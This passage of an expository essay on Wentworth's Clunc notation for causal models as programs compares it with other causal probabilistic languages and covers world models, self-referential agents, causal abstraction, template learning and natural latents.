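OmegaC solves the problem of redrawn noise by making every random variable a function of a single object, ω, that contains all the chance events. An observation narrows down the possible values of ω, while an intervention changes the functions and leaves ω unchanged. When an intervention changes which parts of the program run, OmegaC matches the random draws by their place in the program. One test simulated a car hitting a pedestrian who had stepped out from behind an obstacle. Given a single frame of video and told that the car hit the pedestrian, the program inferred the likely speeds and positions, then reran the scene with the car at the speed limit. It found that the car would probably have hit the pedestrian anyway.

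In OmegaC, a programmer can't intervene directly on a variable inside a function if that variable is out of scope where they write the intervention. They have to rewrite the function to expose it. Clunc avoids this for the copied model's own variables, but not for variables inside that model's submodels.

In *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, Witty, Jensen and colleagues (2019) treat an intervention as an edit to the program's text. They ask whether students' belief in their own ability helps them succeed at a research project, given that skill affects both belief and success. One edit fixes belief at 5, like Pearl's do(). Another represents encouragement by adding 3 to the average belief at each level of skill, so that skill still affects belief. A third represents a test, which raises skill and makes belief match it more closely. The researchers simulated ten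 students under each intervention and ten under none, using a model in which belief did affect success. From the ten ordinary students alone, their program gave a low probability that belief affected success. The probability rose as they added the experimental data.

Clunc as Wentworth presents it can't express the encouragement so directly. In do(student, belief=normal(skill + 3, 1)), "skill" would refer to one of the caller's variables, just as the second a in do(NAND, a=a) does. The modeller would need to have included a variable for encouragement, with a default of 0.

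Wang, Stein and colleagues, in *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, take the opposite approach to Clunc's openness. They rework the core of ChiRho, an existing causal language, so that a model's type, the label a compiler checks before running it, lists the points where a user may intervene. In their example, a car has fuel with probability 0.8 and a working battery with probability 0.9, and needs both to start. Given that the car failed to start, the program computes the probability that it would have started if somebody had refuelled it the night before. It makes a factual and a counterfactual version of the fuel variable but shares the battery between them, and the answer is 9/14, or about 0.64. For a new car with fuel, it would be 0.9. Because the intervention points are declared, a model's author can rename or reorganise everything else without breaking users' programs.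 In Clunc, such changes could break them, because users might rely on any internal name.

All these languages need a rule for every variable, even if its numbers are uncertain. Pearl's theory also covers cases where the modeller knows only the arrows and has some data. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (Román, 2026) builds this part into a language. In one example, treatment A succeeds in 81.3% of cases and treatment B in 83.8%, yet A does better in both the mild and the severe form of the disease. Doctors had given A to most of the severe cases. The language uses the data and the arrows to calculate what would happen if everybody received the same treatment, and gets 13/15 for A and 12/15 for B. It rewrites the intervention as a series of ordinary observations, and reports failure if the arrows and data can't determine an answer. A clunc with the right success rates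 would also give 13/15 and 12/15, but Clunc can't check whether the data were enough to find those rates.

Wentworth's proposal remains distinctive in using do() to call a submodel. OmegaC has one notation for calling a function and another for intervening, and object-oriented networks connect their parts through declared inputs. In Clunc, the same notation that gives the XOR its two bits can also force its left gate to 1, even though nobody designed left as an input.

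## Large world models and abstraction

Wentworth wanted the notation for a much larger model than an adder, one that covers the whole world and belongs to an agent within it. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, such as a person or a robot. The main reason to write its model as a program is that the model is so large.

The agent's memory is a small physical part of the world, so it can't hold an entry for every variable. It certainly can't hold a table with the probability of every possible state, which has 2ⁿ entries for n binary variables and doubles with each new one. A causal DAG is far smaller, because a binary variable with k binary parents needs only 2ᵏ probabilities. A million variables with three parents each need 8 million numbers. But the DAG still grows in proportion to the world, so it doesn't fit in the agent's memory either. A program can be smaller still,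 because it describes each kind of part only once.

The adder shows the difference. Here is what each description stores for the outputs of all the gates, given one pair of numbers to add:

| Description | 32-bit adder (352 gates) | 64-bit adder (704 gates) |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | about 10¹⁰⁶ probabilities | about 10²¹² probabilities |
| Causal DAG | 1,408 probabilities and each gate's parents | 2,816 probabilities and each gate's parents |
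| Program | 4 probabilities and 19 definitions | 4 probabilities and 19 definitions |

The DAG is small only if variables have few parents, since a binary variable with 30 parents needs over a billion probabilities. Wentworth expects few parents because the equations of physics are generally local, so events in one place depend directly only on what was nearby just before.

The program is small only if the world repeats itself, and most conceivable worlds don't. If a complete description of a world takes n bits, there are 2ⁿ possible descriptions, and programs at least 20 bits shorter can reproduce fewer than one in 500,000 of them. As evidence that our world is an exception, Wentworth points out that the laws of physics stay the same over time and that the world is full of similar things, such as cars and trees.

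Similar things still differ, and the agent must store every difference it observes and wants to remember. Suppose a forester models a million trees with a template of 1,000 numbers, and measures the height and girth of each tree. A separate model of every tree would take a billion numbers, while the template and measurements take 2,001,000. The total is about 500 times smaller, but it still grows with every tree measured. Unmeasured trees need no extra storage, because the template's random variables already describe how they might vary. The size argument therefore works for an agent that observes only a small part of a repetitive world, but would fail for one that tried to record everything.

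### Reasoning with the model

A compact model is of little use if every question requires expanding it. In 2024, Wentworth and the researcher David Lorell pictured a Bayesian agent, one that updates its probabilities on evidence and picks the action with the highest expected utility, as having a world model that is a moderately sized program with a lot of recursion. The agent avoids expanding most of that program.

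The agent updates its beliefs using some form of message passing. Newly observed variables send their neighbours a summary of the evidence, the neighbours adjust and send summaries of their own, and the process stops when the adjustments become negligible. Wentworth and Lorell expect most messages to stop early. For example, seeing a bird fly past the office doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the price of gasoline.

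Noise helps keep updates short-range. In a chain of binary variables where each copies the one before with a 10% chance of error, observing the first raises the probability of a matching value ten steps later from 0.5 to only 0.55, and thirty steps later to 0.501. Without noise, a message can travel any distance. In a perfect adder whose first number is 32 ones and whose second is 0, changing the lowest bit of the second number flips all 32 sum bits. Updates can therefore be expected to stay short-range for typical observations, but not for every observation. Wentworth and Lorell say that what the algorithm should look like for large, complex models is an open problem.

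Latent variables, which the agent never observes directly, reduce the number of connections. Early twentieth-century biologists, for example, noticed that some species had similar anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and explained the whole pattern by shared ancestry. A table for 20 binary traits that may all depend on one another needs 1,048,575 independent probabilities. If one binary latent variable explains all the correlations, the model needs only 41, one for the latent variable and two for each trait.

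The agent can also have preferences about latent variables. For example, someone may want their spouse to be happy, not merely to look happy.

The agent needs only the difference in expected utility between its options to choose an action. Somebody choosing between lamb karahi and a sisig burrito for lunch can ignore their father's collection of old milk bottles, because lunch doesn't affect it. The comparison is simplest if utility is a sum of separate terms, since the unaffected terms cancel. One reader found the idea exciting and asked whether anyone could demonstrate it in a videogame. Wentworth and Lorell present no such test, and say they don't think they have the whole story on efficient updating.

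An agent can save more work by storing earlier results, but the stored values may contradict one another. Another reader said that real thinking seemed more disjointed than a single Bayesian world model suggests. Wentworth replied that capturing this was one of the main purposes of writing causal models as programs. If the stored results agree, the agent behaves as though it had one big model, but it actually uses many small submodel instances that interact only occasionally.

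### Where an observation belongs

Before an agent can update on an observation, it must work out which variable the observation is about. Wentworth called this the indexing problem in 2020. A database user, for example, may take a "date" field for the day somebody signed a document when it is the day of delivery. Someone trying to work out where an old photograph was taken faces the same problem.

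With an ordinary causal DAG, the agent can at least list the variables and write each value beside its name, but a program may represent more variables than the agent can list. In Wentworth's example, a programmer steps through the factorial program with a debugger, without knowing the starting n. The debugger shows that factorial(n−1) in the second block from the top is 7. No whole number has a factorial of 7, so this value contradicts the model. Wentworth asked only how to record the value without expanding the whole chain of blocks, and put aside how to update on it.

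One solution is to store a path, such as "follow the recursive call once, then read `recurse_result`". But the programmer may know only that the block is between ten and twenty calls deep, and the agent should be able to record that uncertainty too. Wentworth said he did not have a complete answer, but he expected it to resemble an equation with the world model on one side and a structure of the same shape on the other, filled in only where there is data.

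These addresses increase the space needed to store differences. Identifying one of the adder's 352 gates takes 9 bits, in addition to the bits needed to record what the engineer found there.

### A model that contains its owner

The agent is part of the world, so a complete world model includes the agent, and therefore the agent's world model. Wentworth compared the solution to a quine, a program that contains its own description and can print its own source code. Clunc makes this easy, because a definition can refer to itself by name:

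```
world = Clunc {
    rain = random.bernoulli(0.3)
    agent = do(planner, model=world)
    wet = rain and not agent.umbrella
}
planner = Clunc {
    model = none                               # the caller supplies this
    umbrella = chance(model, "rain") > 0.2     # take it if rain is likely enough
}
```

Here `chance` stands for a routine that estimates a probability from many copies of a model. Clunc has no such routine. Fully expanded, the world contains a planner, whose model contains another planner, and so on forever. Lazy evaluation needs only the first few layers. The planner looks up the chance of rain, finds 0.3 and takes the umbrella.

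Now suppose the planner checks the chance of getting wet instead. Every copy in which it rains needs its own planner's decision, which needs more copies, so the calculation never ends. No decision would satisfy the rule anyway. If the agent takes the umbrella, its chance of getting wet is 0, so it should leave the umbrella at home. But if it does that, the chance is 0.3, so it should take the umbrella.

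Intervening on the decision breaks the loop. The chance of getting wet is 0.3 in `do(world, agent=do(planner, umbrella=0))` and 0 with `umbrella=1`. Both calculations finish because neither uses the planner's rule. Based on how game theory works, Wentworth suspected that an agent could answer a class of such planning questions efficiently. He did not know how to set them up so that the algorithm would be correct and always stop.

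A reader asked why the agent couldn't treat itself as a black box. Wentworth answered that it could in theory, but that an agent shown a scan of its own brain should be able to learn something from it.

### Hiding detail and discarding it

Wentworth's main reason for developing the notation was abstraction, and the 2020 post says that submodels make layers of abstraction natural because they can encapsulate lower-level behaviour. Encapsulation and abstraction are different, however. A full adder that calls `do(XOR, a=a, b=b).result` doesn't mention the four gates inside, but the computer still has to simulate their voltages to get the result. Abstraction replaces the circuit with a smaller model that has no voltages at all:

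```
SUM_32 = Model {
    a = 0                        # now a whole number
    b = 0
    result = (a + b) mod 2^32    # keep the lowest 32 bits
}
```

This works because most of the discarded detail affects nothing else. Wentworth's *Why is abstraction useful?* gives the example of typing "4+3" into a computer. The exact voltages in the processor's arithmetic unit affect things a few microns away only through the numbers that pass in and out. Reuse plays little part in this. In *Examples of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth lists the layers engineers use, from electric fields through voltages and bits to arithmetic, and mostly ignores the repeated parts of circuits as not particularly relevant.

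Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give a test for whether a small causal model is faithful to a large one. It needs a rule for translating states of the large model into states of the small one. For any permitted intervention, two routes must then lead to the same place. Suppose that 1 volt stands for the bit 1 and 0 volts for the bit 0:

1. Set the inputs of the XOR to 0.93 and 0.08 volts, simulate the gates, and translate the output voltage into a bit.
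2. Translate the inputs into the bits 1 and 0, and apply XOR to the bits.

If the output voltage is 0.97, both routes give 1.

The test depends on which interventions are permitted. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters fall into three groups, and the small model keeps only each group's total. Showing the voters an advertisement has a counterpart in the small model, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes has none. Likewise, nothing in SUM_32 corresponds to forcing the left gate of one XOR to 1. In another example, the large model has an object's speed, height and mass, and the small model has its kinetic and potential energy. No intervention on the energies matches changing the mass alone, because the effect depends on the discarded speed and height.

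Trouble also arises when two interventions look the same in the small model but have different effects. For example, inputs of 0.55 and 0.93 volts might both count as a 1 but produce different outputs. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) points out that most existing definitions of causal abstraction fail in such cases, and proposes one that handles them. Chip designers avoid the problem by keeping voltages out of the middle range.

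Because of noise, real abstractions usually pass the test only approximately. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) allows for this. SUM_32 matches the circuit more closely when the gates are more reliable. If each gate errs 1% of the time, as in the earlier calculations, and the circuit adds 0 to a number whose 32 bits are all ones, all the sum bits are right only about 6% of the time. If each gate errs once in a trillion operations, the chance of a wrong sum is below one in a billion.

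*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) proves that a common kind of abstraction always consists of three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. The step from the circuit to SUM_32 uses all three, dropping the gates inside each adder, merging 32 bits into one number, and merging ranges of voltages into 0 and 1.

A modeller could apply the same operations badly, such as by keeping only whether each number is odd or even. That smaller model would also pass the test, but it would be useless for finding the sum. Wentworth made a similar point with questions about a circuit's voltages, the mass of its components, and the number of protons in a wire, modulo 3. Each question needs completely different information, so no small model is enough to answer them all. Clunc provides a format for all these abstractions but no way to choose among them.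 Beckers and Halpern also leave open which of their definitions suits which application.

### Finding the templates

The discussion so far assumes that someone has supplied the submodels. The 2020 post also describes the inverse problem of finding the templates in a world full of variations on them, and working out which things match which templates. A program that solved this problem would learn from raw data that there are cars and trees, and could then represent "corvette with a flat tire" as a template with one change.

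A learner could start from the preference for diagrams with short descriptions in Wentworth's 2019 post on symmetry. This preference would serve as its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data. The prior would give even an infinite DAG a probability above zero if the DAG's structure repeats.

Such a prior balances the bits needed for templates against the bits needed for exceptions. Suppose half of 1,000 trees are birches, and a single tree template needs 5 extra bits of correction for each birch, or 2,500 bits in total. Adding a second template takes 500 bits, plus 1 bit per tree to say which template it uses, or 1,500 bits, so two templates are better. With only 100 trees, the totals are 250 bits for one template and 600 for two, so one is better. So the learner should distinguish more kinds of things as it sees more of them.

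This gives a way to choose between answers but not a way to find them. Wentworth left open whether such a learning method would be computable and what data would make it practical. He hoped that looking inside systems would help. For example, someone studying a program on a server could examine the machine with a screwdriver and a tiny oscilloscope to rule out many programs that would give the same replies.

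Later researchers have had a language model write the program. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tested this on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. A story might describe Peyton and Avery losing to Blake and Casey, followed by questions about how strong Peyton is and who would win a new match. For each story, the language model Llama-3.1-70B translated the results and questions into code, proposed relevant background knowledge, and wrote a probabilistic program to connect them. A standard algorithm then calculated the answers.

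The programs reuse definitions much as Clunc does. One function returns an athlete's strength, which is always the same for a given athlete. Another returns effort, which varies from match to match. When a story mentioned that Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle, one program added a 5% chance of such an injury in each match and cut an injured athlete's pulling strength by 30%.

The researchers compared the answers with people's judgments in three experiments:

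| Experiment | What the stories contained | Stories | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full explanation of how strength, effort or accuracy decides a match | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | A brief description of the sport | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | A brief description and an unexpected detail written by another participant | 9 | 20 |

Overall, the programs matched people's judgments better than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned in words first. The gap was largest in the third experiment. In biathlon, the methods did about equally well.

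This is evidence that small causal programs describe some human reasoning well, but it doesn't solve the inverse problem. The templates came from the language model's training and from example programs in its instructions, and the score measured agreement with people rather than accuracy. The system was good at rearranging parts it had seen but struggled to invent new ones. It couldn't handle "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers added an example program that ordered events in time. Llama-3.1-70B is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and Wong and colleagues expected stronger models to be better at both answering directly and writing programs.

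### Natural latents

Even a learner that predicts perfectly might use strange templates. For example, one agent can explain the rolls of a loaded die by an unknown bias, while another makes identical predictions by storing a complicated pattern of correlations between rolls, with no bias variable. Wentworth and Lorell wrote in a 2024 post that minds mostly seem to settle on similar latent variables in practice. A reader objected that this agreement is less impressive among people who share a language and culture, since remote societies have many words that are hard to translate.

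In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that two agents' latent variables must match under certain conditions. The agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Alice's is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either observation alone determines its value.

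If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent Bob uses. Anything that X₁ and X₂ both reveal is information they share, and Bob's latent contains all such information. Only a natural latent guarantees that Alice can do this calculation. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, or he could use X₂. For Alice to be able to calculate her latent in either case, it must follow from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

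The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same again. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The more common side is nearly redundant, because the average uncertainty about the first batch's answer is only 0.058 bits given the second batch. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. The theorem then implies that somebody who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

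Natural latents give a reason to prefer some abstractions over others, which Clunc does not. Suppose an engineer measures the voltage at two points on a wire, with independent noise at each. Either reading is almost enough to tell whether the wire carries a 0 or a 1, and once the bit is known, the remaining variations in the two readings are unrelated. The bit is therefore an approximate natural latent. But many sets of observations have no natural latent, and the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂.

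*Natural Latents* keeps the latent variables and causal DAG notation of the earlier work but drops submodels, recursion and do(). Its diagrams represent claims about how an existing probability distribution factors, rather than defining a model. The temperature of a gas is an approximate natural latent because measurements of any two well-separated regions give nearly the same value, but the theorem doesn't predict what would happen if somebody heated the gas.
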